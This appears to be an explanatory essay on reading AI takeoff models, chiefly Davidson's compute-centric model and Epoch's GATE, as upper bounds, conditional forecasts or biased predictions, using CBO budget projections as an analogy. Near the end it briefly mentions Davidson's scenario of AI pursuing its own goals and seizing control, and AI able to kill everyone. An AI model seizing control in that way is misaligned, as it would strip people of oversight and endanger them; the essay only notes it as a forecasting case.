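# How to read AI takeoff models that leave out frictions: upper bounds, conditional forecasts or biased predictions

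## What takeoff models calculate and what they leave out

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do some human work to AI that can do all of it. The idea that this could happen quickly dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good gave no numbers, but takeoff models try to supply them. They are sets of equations, mostly borrowed from growth economics, that turn assumptions about spending, chips, algorithms and researchers into a number of years or a growth rate.

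*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the intelligence explosion Good predicted need not happen if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some step in the process does not speed up with the others. Whether it happens depends on the magnitudes involved, which people disagree about.

### From inputs to a duration

Much of the later work builds on a model that Tom Davidson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how much calendar time separates AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, from AI that could readily automate 100%. A task counts as readily automatable when automating it would be profitable and organisations could finish the engineering and workflow changes within one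 year if they prioritised it.

To get from tasks to years he needs a unit of progress, and the unit is effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at any date,

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result therefore counts as much as doubling the number of chips. Because the three factors are multiplied together, their growth rates add up.

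The duration is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is that training fully capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% kind. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (a bit more than tripling), crossing that gap takes eight years. But that growth rate reflects only human effort and money, and most of a takeoff model is there to calculate what happens when AI starts to help.

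Some models calculate something other than this kind of duration. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, produces year-by-year paths for output, investment and the share of tasks that AI performs. Other models calculate whether growth explodes and, if so, when.

### The research equation and the feedback loop

Nearly all of these models describe research with some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

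dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research effort. The constant δ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice the progress because they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress.

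The ratio λ/β combines the two effects. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring it, shows that when technology and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. One doubling of effort therefore eventually produces λ/β doublings of A. Estimates vary widely by field. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an earlier estimate of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole US economy. Davidson gets about 5 for computer hardware and about 1.25 for AI software, though the software figure depends on an estimate of past spending that he calls shaky.

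Suppose now that AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, progress accelerates. If λ is less than β, progress slows down even though no human is holding it back. With λ = 1 and returns of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long. The result therefore depends heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

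Treating better AI as equivalent to more AI is also a strong assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency (research output per unit of computation on tasks AI already does) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). The paper's objection to the benchmark model is that, without this separation, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models.

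In a second feedback loop, better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more chips and research, which improve AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the research loop and find that growth becomes explosive when the loops' combined strength outweighs diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time.

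A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggests that the real loop is not yet that strong. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this effect is growing.

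### Why one missing task can matter so much

The research equation needs a value for R when AI can do some research tasks and people still have to do the others. The same problem comes up for the economy as a whole. Modellers handle both with a production function that combines tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With two equally important tasks it reads

Y = (½ T₁^ρ + ½ T₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

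Y is total output, T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. Full models use a continuum of tasks instead of two, but the logic is the same.

Suppose AI takes over task 1 and people keep task 2. The outcome depends heavily on which side of one the elasticity falls:

| Task 1 done | Task 2 done | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
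| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

With σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in task 1 only doubles output, and no further increase can push output past 2. If task 2 stops, output falls to zero, which is what it means for a task to be essential. This holds for any elasticity below one. With σ = 2, after the same increase in task 1, stopping task 2 barely reduces output.

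Workers can also move to tasks that haven't been automated. If those who used to do task 1 move to task 2 and double its output, the ceiling in the σ = 0.5 column rises from 2 to 4. Davidson's toy calculation includes this move. His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of two thirds. At that value, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. So even a model in which every task is essential can produce very large gains if the share of automated tasks keeps rising. Economists who expect small effects from AI tend to doubt that the share will keep rising, or think the elasticity is lower.

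*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of Davidson's model, centers on three functions of this type: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research.

### What AI can do and what AI does

Davidson's milestones concern what AI could readily do, even if nobody has deployed it. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve, whether or not anyone uses them, while impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the economy or another domain grows. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction within the laboratory. AI might be able to match human researchers at equal cost while people go on doing the research because of regulation or the slow spread of new tools.

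AI may also improve quickly at the narrow skills that make algorithms more efficient, many of which produce results a computer can check, without improving nearly as fast at the broad range of work people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues show that the research loop could then sustain its own acceleration without accelerating economic growth.

A single model can estimate both AI capability and its economic impact, but the two estimates do not deserve equal trust. In the median result of Davidson's simulations, gross world product is doubling in 0.7 years one year before full automation. He adds that the model leaves out lags in deploying AI, which strongly suggests that its economic growth figures are too high. The omission affects capability estimates less, but it still affects them, because AI has to be used in AI research before it can speed that research up. Davidson expects impact takeoff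 to be slower than capability takeoff overall, with the important exception that AI well beyond human level might eliminate the delays, in which case its impact could arrive quite suddenly.

### Frictions, accelerants and the word "frictionless"

A friction is any real-world factor that makes takeoff slower than a model's equations imply. Hospitals are the usual example. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists obstacles to the routine use of an AI system that reads medical scans well: device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state credentialing boards. Takeoff is also slower because workers take time to move out of automated jobs, and because somebody has to collect training data for tasks that leave no digital trace.

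An accelerant is any real-world factor that makes takeoff faster than a model's equations imply. A sudden jump in capability would be one, because in Davidson's model AI improves only smoothly as inputs grow. AI-driven invention outside the AI industry is another, because *GATE* holds all non-AI technology constant. Epoch concedes that this may make its estimate of AI's economic effects too conservative.

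Some omitted factors could either lengthen or shorten takeoff. Davidson thinks that including data in the model would lengthen takeoff if good data is slow to accumulate and shorten it if not. A delay in adoption doesn't necessarily lengthen takeoff either, because takeoff duration is the interval between two milestones. If adoption lags capability by three years at both milestones, the interval does not change. If weak AI takes five years to spread and strong AI takes one, takeoff measured by adoption is four years shorter than in the model, although both milestones come later.

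Models described as frictionless still include some frictions, mostly from physics, engineering and investment, but largely omit those from law, institutions and habit. The exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find, and an elasticity below one means that the slowest task holds back the others. Davidson includes a delay between designing better chips and producing them, and he assigns some tasks to machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work, but with no additional capital, would raise GDP only about sixfold. *GATE* makes rapid expansion of computing disproportionately expensive, assumes that about 30% of the hardware wears out each year, and caps total computation by the heat the planet can shed. But it also assumes that one benevolent planner makes all investment decisions and, in its default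 setting, that workers move between tasks instantly.

Defenders of the models do not deny this. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard growth theory predicts explosive growth whenever AI can effectively substitute for human labour. They define explosive growth as output rising at least 30% in a year. One of their models still predicts it with investment delays of a few years, and they complain that many objections are not quantified. Yet they give widespread automation and explosive growth this century only about even odds, and warn that the prediction applies economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested. On this view, a takeoff model calculates what follows if certain assumptions hold.

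Critics argue that the omissions bias these models toward faster takeoff. AI Frontiers finds that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, and attributes part of the gap to institutional friction and to tasks that may resist automation. If a model leaves these out, the critics argue, anyone who reads its headline number as a prediction will expect takeoff to be faster than it turns out to be.

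## Upper bound, conditional forecast and biased prediction defined

Suppose a model that leaves out new regulation gives a takeoff duration of four years. A reader could take this to mean that takeoff will last at least four years, that it will last about four years if governments pass no new rules, or simply that it will last about four years. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

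### Upper bounds on speed

An upper bound on speed is a rate that the real takeoff will not exceed. If takeoff lasts for a time M in the model and D in reality, treating the model as an upper bound means claiming that D ≥ M. A takeoff shorter than M would refute this claim, whatever the cause, but one ten times as long as M would not, so the bound alone is not enough to estimate how long takeoff will last.

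The usual argument for treating such a model as an upper bound on takeoff speed is that the real world only adds delays. This assumes, first, that every factor the model omits slows takeoff. (It would be enough for the omitted frictions to outweigh the omitted accelerants, but showing this requires estimating both.) It also assumes that the model's parameters do not make takeoff too slow. If a modeller assumes that ideas get harder to find more quickly than they really do, the real takeoff can be faster than the modelled one even if every omitted factor is a friction.

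Recent evidence bears on the second premise. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They don't know yet whether the model's parameters or its structure were at fault. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. But if the estimate is about right, the model's forecast was too slow, and nobody could have found that error by listing the frictions the model omits.

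Many models are run thousands of times with different parameters, and the headline result is the median. A median can't be a bound, because half of the runs are faster. Someone can still defend the claim, for each run, that if the real parameters had that run's values, the real takeoff would last at least as long as the run's. A reader who wants a bound on the real takeoff therefore has to look at the fast end of the distribution and trust that the modeller made the range wide enough.

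### Conditional forecasts and the budget baseline

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if stated assumptions hold. It gives P(D | A), the probability of each duration D given assumptions A, but not the probability of A.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes forecasts of this kind every year. It projects federal revenue, spending and debt on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place. Congress can use these projections as a benchmark to measure the effect of a proposed law. They "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes", according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*.

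In early 2025, many of the tax cuts that Congress had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year. CBO's *Projections of Deficits and Debt Under an Alternative Scenario for the Budget* (2025) projected that federal debt would reach 156% of GDP in 2055 if the law did not change and the cuts expired. It projected 220% if Congress extended the cuts and also gave up a further $150 billion a year over the first decade, then a fixed percentage of GDP each year after that. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they assume different laws. Congress extended the tax cuts that July (ThinkAdvisor, 2026), so nobody will ever directly observe whether the 156% figure was right.

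The baseline can still be tested. To score an old projection, CBO adjusts it for the estimated effect of every law passed since, then counts the remaining difference from the actual outcome as error. In a review of its projections since 1984, CBO found that by this measure it had overestimated deficits by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and underestimated them by 0.1% five years ahead. The typical error was much larger, at 1% of GDP one year ahead and 2% five years ahead, but overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

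A conditional forecast can therefore still be tested after an assumption fails, if someone can estimate how much the failure changed the outcome. Without that estimate, a miss counts against the forecast only if the assumptions held. Even then, a single miss rarely refutes the forecast completely. The miss is stronger evidence against the forecast if the forecast gave that outcome a low probability.

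All this requires assumptions that someone can check, and even "current law" needs careful definition. In *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*, the budget watchdog CRFB points out that CBO's baseline differs in several ways from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws. For instance, CBO assumes that Social Security and Medicare will keep paying in full after their trust funds run out.

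Tariffs cause a different difficulty, because whether CBO made a bad forecast or a good one whose assumption failed depends partly on how it counts errors. Its January 2025 projection used the tariffs in force on January 17 and put customs duties at $76 billion. The new administration then raised tariffs, and duties came to $195 billion. CBO does not try to predict such changes, but by convention it counts their effects as errors because they can be hard to separate from everything else (CBO 2026). The tariff changes account for about half of its revenue error for the year.

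### Bias

A model's output is biased if, when used as a prediction of what will happen, it is expected to err in one direction. A bias towards fast takeoff means that the expected value of D is greater than M. To show bias, a critic has to show that someone uses M as an unconditional prediction and give reasons for expecting the error to go in a particular direction. The objection that the model leaves out a lot and could be badly wrong is about accuracy, since it doesn't say which way the error is likely to go.

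CBO can measure bias directly across a series of budget projections, as the tendency to err in the same direction. There will be no long series of AI takeoffs to average over, so we have to estimate a takeoff model's expected error from an argument about what it omits or from the record of similar forecasts.

Which number counts as the prediction also matters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI far exceeds human ability within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail of late outcomes, the most likely value usually comes before the median, and the median before the average. A reader who mistakes the most likely value for the average gets a date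 that is too early, or a duration that is too short, even from a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

A forecast can be right given its assumptions but biased when quoted without them. CBO assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would expire, but noted that outside forecasters gave some probability to their extension. Because extension would raise deficits, CBO's deficit figure, quoted as a plain prediction, would be expected to understate them, even if CBO's arithmetic was perfect. The same assumption made very little difference to CBO's GDP forecast, because the effects of expiry on labour supply and on investment largely offset each other.

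Knowing the direction of one omission's effect also doesn't tell us the total effect of everything left out. CBO (2026) estimates that the 2025 law extending the tax cuts added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over ten years, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. After all other changes, projected deficits were $1.4 trillion higher than a year before. A critic who had considered only the tax cuts would have been right that projected deficits would rise, but would have greatly overestimated the increase.

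NTU, a US taxpayers' group, has argued that budget projections would be much more accurate if the baseline assumed that current policies continue. That may well be true, but it is an argument about which condition makes the most useful prediction, and it doesn't show that the projections under current law were wrong. Similarly, many complaints that a takeoff model is unrealistic may be good reasons to choose different assumptions, but they don't show that the model is wrong about what would follow from the assumptions it made.

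An upper bound on takeoff speed is biased when used as a prediction. If the real takeoff cannot be shorter than the model's duration M and might be longer, its expected duration is longer than M. Anyone who defends a model by calling its output an upper bound therefore concedes the critics' point that it is biased as a prediction. But a biased model doesn't necessarily give an upper bound, since it can be too fast on average and still be too slow in some cases.

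Here is how the four-year figure would fare in four possible futures:

| What happens | As an upper bound on speed | As a conditional forecast | As a plain prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new regulation, 4 years | Holds | Supported | Right |
| No new regulation, 9 years | Holds | Evidence against it | Too fast |
| New regulation, 9 years | Holds | Not tested, unless someone can estimate the delay | Too fast |
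| New regulation, 2 years | Refuted | Evidence against it, if regulation only causes delay | Too slow |

A failed assumption can excuse a miss only if the failure pushes the outcome in the direction of the miss. In the last row, the assumption failed, but that doesn't excuse the miss. If regulation delays takeoff, then without it takeoff would have been even shorter than two years.

### Assumptions that can never hold

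Some assumptions are false in every possible future. The standard version of *GATE* gives the planner who makes all investment decisions perfect foresight, which nobody will ever have. Textbooks define P(D | A) as the probability of D and A together divided by the probability of A, a ratio that is undefined when A has probability zero. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, but the phrase needs another meaning for an assumption like this one.

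Physicists have long used models of things that do not exist, such as frictionless planes. The philosopher Ernan McMullin explained why this can be legitimate in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). Scientists simplify deliberately to make a problem manageable, and can later improve the model by putting the complications back a few at a time. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) retraces one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although some electrons move fast enough for it to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld then added it. His version refined Bohr's energy levels and reduced to Bohr's model for electrons moving much more slowly than light. This gave physicists a reason to trust Bohr's results within a certain range, even though they never found an atom that met his assumptions.

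We can test a takeoff model that makes an impossible assumption by replacing it with a more realistic one and checking whether the output changes little, or in an understandable way. Luo and Chua cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed. Explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's work meets this standard for one idealisation, since it still occurs when investment is delayed by a few years.

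Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan doubt that modellers can work this way, because scientists rarely begin with the whole world and strip details away, so they have no list of removed details to put back. This is a serious problem for takeoff models, because nobody has a complete list of frictions. Luo and Chua reply that comparing a simple model with a somewhat more realistic one is enough to justify the simple one within limits. That seems right for qualitative results, such as whether growth accelerates at all, but estimates of how long takeoff lasts are more sensitive to omitted frictions. Adding ten frictions one after another might preserve the acceleration but triple the number of years it takes.

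### Forecasts that undermine their own assumptions

Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article, they call for a pause. Four months earlier, Axios' *First look* (2026) had reported the same group's proposal for a verified slowdown by the US and China, which would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If governments act on the warning, the assumption will not hold, and the forecast will be untested rather than false.

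The condition "if governments do not intervene" is ambiguous when governments are more likely to intervene in a fast takeoff. Suppose that without intervention, takeoff is equally likely to last two years or eight, and that governments would intervene in 80% of takeoffs heading for two years and 20% of those heading for eight. Out of 100 possible takeoffs, governments then leave alone 10 fast ones and 40 slow ones. Only one in five takeoffs without intervention is fast, because governments mostly stay out when takeoff is slow. But if something kept governments out regardless of speed, half of takeoffs would be fast, and a model that put the chance at one half would be correct about that case.

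Takeoff models calculate what would happen if something prevented governments from intervening. P(D | A), read strictly, describes the takeoffs in which governments happen not to intervene. The two differ when intervention depends on takeoff speed, so a modeller who calls an output conditional should say which one it is.

Read as a plain prediction, this kind of output will tend to be too fast, because intervention is most likely in the futures where takeoff would be fastest. The direction of this bias still needs an argument, because governments alarmed by a fast takeoff might also spend heavily to win the race, which could speed it up.

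### When "conditional" becomes an excuse

A conditional forecast can also become impossible to refute if its defenders explain every miss by finding an assumption that failed. Philosophers have debated the same complaint about ceteris paribus laws, which hold only "other things being equal". Such laws are common in economics, biology and psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) contrasts with physics. According to Kowalenko (2011), the standard objections are that these laws are hopelessly vague, untestable, vacuous or false. "Takeoff lasts four years unless something interferes" is vacuous because any other duration would show that something interfered.

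One answer in that debate is that a hedged law keeps its content if its defenders can explain each exception using evidence other than the exception itself. Someone who blames a takeoff model's error on regulation should be able to point to the regulation, show that the model's stated assumptions already excluded it, and estimate how long it delayed progress. If new rules delayed progress by eight months and the forecast was off by five years, most of the error still counts against the model.

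CBO comes close to this standard. It fixes a cut-off date for the laws it includes. When it later adjusts a projection for a new law, it uses the effect estimated around the time Congress passed that law, so hindsight can't shrink the error. After adjustment for later legislation, its projections of total spending for the following year were too high in 25 of 32 cases, by 1.7% on average. A conditional forecast can therefore be biased even after accounting for changes in the law.

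Some AI forecasters do not use the excuse. The stated goal of *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", so the charge of bias applies to it directly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. By November 2026 the same group had found that its newer model predicted slower progress than had occurred. The group has erred in both directions, so a critic who alleges bias towards speed needs more evidence than a model's omission of frictions.

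## Davidson's three-year estimate before and after his own correction

Davidson corrected the output of his own model, so we can see how someone who knew its omissions in detail interpreted it. One table in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives the distribution of takeoff durations from the model, which he calls the Full Takeoff Model. A second table gives his own probabilities after he allowed for what the model leaves out. Some of the inputs have changed a lot since then, so both tables show what he believed in 2023 rather than a current forecast.

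### How eight years became three

The calculation begins with the gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which Davidson estimated from scattered evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from how IQ varies with brain size in people gave one or two. If the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months instead of seconds, the gap is more than five. He settled on four but thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

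Davidson first estimated how quickly people could cross this gap without help from AI, assuming companies built the systems only to demonstrate them. Effective compute in the largest training run would at first grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because developers would put a rising share of the world's AI chips into that one run. When the share stopped rising, growth would fall to about 0.4. The average is roughly 0.5, which gives the eight years. The full model lengthened the estimate to 12 years because it treats human investment more carefully and includes some bottlenecks that this simple version ignores.

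Letting AI do part of the research then cut the 12 years to about five. A simplified calculation in the report gives almost the same speed-up. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Suppose x falls at a constant rate without AI's help and 1/x times as fast with it, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time without AI's help. With it, the time is the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.32, so takeoff is 2.5 times as fast.

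The last two years of the reduction came when Davidson replaced his single best guesses with ranges. He ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters (a Monte Carlo analysis) and redrew any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This check tends to exclude combinations of a large gap and a low requirement for full automation, so the median gap in the remaining runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the median duration dropped to about four years. In many runs, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already accelerating its own development when takeoff began. This lowered the median duration to 2.9 years.

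### What he changed by eye

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. The table shows the years from 20% to 100% automation, first for tasks in the whole economy and then for tasks in software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Economy, model | Economy, Davidson | AI research, model | AI research, Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
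| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The durations in the research columns are longer because they start earlier. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of the economy, it may already have automated most research tasks.

Davidson lengthened his takeoff estimate by about 30% in general, to allow for lags in using AI in AI research, delays in moving people out of automated work, and chores such as gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump.

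These corrections nearly cancel at the median. Making every run 30% longer would raise the median for the whole economy from 2.9 years to 3.8. Replacing a tenth of those runs with takeoffs of under a year would then lower it to about 3.2. The same two steps would raise the median for AI research from 4.3 years to about 4.9. Davidson's rounded figures of 3 and 5 are therefore about what his two corrections imply, and rounding partly explains why the research median changes more.

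The corrections don't cancel at the extremes. Only 1% of the model's runs for the whole economy lasted less than 0.3 years, but Davidson gave a takeoff that short a 10% chance. At the slow end, he raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20, a 60% increase that is twice his general correction for frictions.

Davidson thought the real takeoff might well be faster than almost all of the runs, so he did not treat the output as an upper bound on speed. He also didn't think the median was too fast. His corrections imply that the model's range was too narrow. But if bias is defined by expected duration, his table does imply some bias towards fast takeoff. The corrections made the slow end years longer and the fast end only months shorter, so the average duration rose even though the median hardly changed.

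Davidson himself thought that omitting frictions makes the model too fast, and he estimated their effect at about 30%. A critic who thinks his median is too fast therefore has to argue that frictions matter more than this, or that a sudden jump is less likely than he thought. He found the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing and gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial one, meaning more than ten years of progress at previous rates all at once. Without any allowance for jumps, his median would have been nearly four years.

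Even the adjusted table is conditional. It does not account for unusually large efforts to slow AI down, such as holding back deployment for more than six months because of catastrophic risks. It also assumes that AI reaches full automation by 2100, which did not happen in at least a tenth of the model's runs. Some of those runs might have had very long takeoffs. Davidson called his probabilities "still massively in flux".

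### A year of adjustment inside the definition

All these durations depend on what counts as "readily". In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson excludes tasks that AI could do only after people spent a long time restructuring workflows and preparing suitable inputs. If an insurer would need three years to reorganise its claims department around an AI system, the department's tasks don't count, however capable the system is. They count once AI is good enough that the insurer could make the change profitably within a year.

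The definition therefore allows up to a year for adjustment, but a task counts even if nobody has begun adjusting. This doesn't justify adding a year to the three-year median, because the allowance applies at both milestones and may mainly shorten the interval between them.

This happens because jobs are bundles of connected tasks. It is hard to hand a fifth of a job to a machine when the rest depends on one person knowing the full context. Firms usually solve this by reorganising, but that typically takes decades. If only changes that take a year or less count, AI may reach the 20% milestone shortly before it can take over whole jobs. Davidson chose a smaller gap partly for this reason. The difficulty of reorganising is a friction, but it shortens the measured duration of takeoff here because it delays the start more than the end.

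*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an assessment of the report, accepts that a delay of this kind can shift the results in the same direction as a smaller gap, but doubts that the two are interchangeable. In some of the model's runs, software progress accelerates towards infinite speed, which can only happen if the delay between inventing something and using it also shrinks towards zero. If every improvement in AI takes at least a month to put to use, this month's research depends on AI that existed a month ago. That AI was finite, so progress during the month is finite too. Takeoff could still be very fast, but it would follow a different path, which choosing a smaller gap would not reproduce.

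Davidson expected actual deployment to take longer. He estimated about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, but about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and AI doing more than 95%. Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth. He also expected workers and organisations that stood to lose their place to resist, and people to be cautious about handing over decisions to AI even when they had good evidence that it was safe.

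Davidson wasn't confident in the ten-year estimate, which assumes that AI does what people intend. Companies might keep their best systems for their own research until they had one far beyond human ability, then release it all at once. Very capable AI might also find legitimate ways around the obstacles, such as persuading regulators with good evidence. If AI instead pursued its own goals and seized control, he thought its impact would rise faster than its capabilities had.

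The three-year and ten-year figures measure different things, so the second is not a correction of the first. Davidson expected actual use to follow capability fairly closely in AI research, which has no customers to win over and faces fewer regulations. The ten-year figure is more relevant to someone planning for changes in employment, while someone worried about what AI could do inside a laboratory needs a figure closer to three years.

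The estimate can change again if the interval starts with an economic milestone and ends with a capability milestone. One example is the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy to AI that could kill everyone "if it wanted to". Deployment lags delay the first milestone but not the second, so Davidson expected this interval to be many years shorter than in the model. He thought it could plausibly be negative, meaning that the dangerous capability would arrive before the $10 trillion.

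### Objections to the model's structure

Some critics think that adjusting for a list of omissions misses larger problems. The reviewer considers the gap the most important input and objects to how Davidson combined the evidence for it. Comparisons of human brains, or of language models on similar tests, don't capture how much harder some kinds of work are for AI than others, so they suggest only a minimum for the gap. If several methods each give a minimum, Davidson should use the largest rather than an average. On this argument, the gap is probably bigger than four orders of magnitude and takeoff is slower.

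But the reviewer also saw a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and be much faster than in the report. A new trick like "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, might bring AI to human level within a few years, which the report's model can't represent well. Without such a trick, the reviewer expected takeoff to be slower than in the report. Davidson's adjusted table similarly puts more probability at both ends.

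Another critic went through the model's code and found an assumption that isn't visible in the headline results, which is that the gap between 20% and 100% automation also determines how much compute the easiest tasks require. In Davidson's best guess, AI needs 10³² operations of effective compute to do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to do them all. If new evidence showed that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹, but changed nothing about the first 20%, the code would still cut the requirement for the easiest 5% to less than a tenth of what it was. The model assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, so they would start about two and a half years earlier, and their money would speed up AI development. With these inputs, takeoff lasts 8.6 years, compared with 11 when the critic removed the link from the code.

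Davidson argued in defence that if tasks are bunched above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched below it too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect. He had also written that he expected the gap between roughly 1% and 20% automation to be at least as big as the gap between 20% and 100%, but in the code it is about half as big, measured in orders of magnitude.

The same critic argued that someone should show that the model roughly resembles the real process before asking which way its omissions push the estimate. For example, AI may create new kinds of work that it is bad at. Davidson suggested handling this by making tasks harder to substitute for one another and raising the compute needed for full automation. But the right increase depends on which new tasks appear and how quickly, so a user would have to forecast much of takeoff before running the model. This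 is a good reason to distrust the precision of both of Davidson's tables, but it isn't evidence of bias, since an error in the model's structure could make the predicted takeoff too slow or too fast.

A further critique offered five arguments for later arrival dates. One of its tests lowered λ, the exponent on research effort, from 0.7 to 0.1, so that doubling the effort makes research only 7% faster instead of about 62%. This delayed full automation by five years with Davidson's best guesses for everything else, and by less with his most aggressive settings. The critic agreed that the five-year figure needed that qualification. A later arrival date also doesn't necessarily mean a longer takeoff. In Davidson's model, for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a larger gap makes takeoff longer but full automation arrives sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and helps with the rest.

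In replies to readers, Davidson conceded that the model has other omissions. It moves people instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, though he thought a delay would matter less in AI research than elsewhere. AI might automate all of trucking, but he didn't expect it to take over an entire job within AI research while other jobs there remained. He called the model's treatment of investment a significant weakness, since it assumes that spending will surge and leaves out whether firms can earn the money back. If they couldn't, they might never afford training runs that cost much more than $5 billion.

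### Inputs that have moved since 2023

Investment has so far turned out much as Davidson expected. After the wake-up, his model triples the largest training run's share of the world's chips each year until that share reaches a cap, while total spending on chips doubles about every three years, so spending on the largest run grows nearly fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That covers far more than one training run, but it makes a shortage of money seem less likely to slow takeoff.

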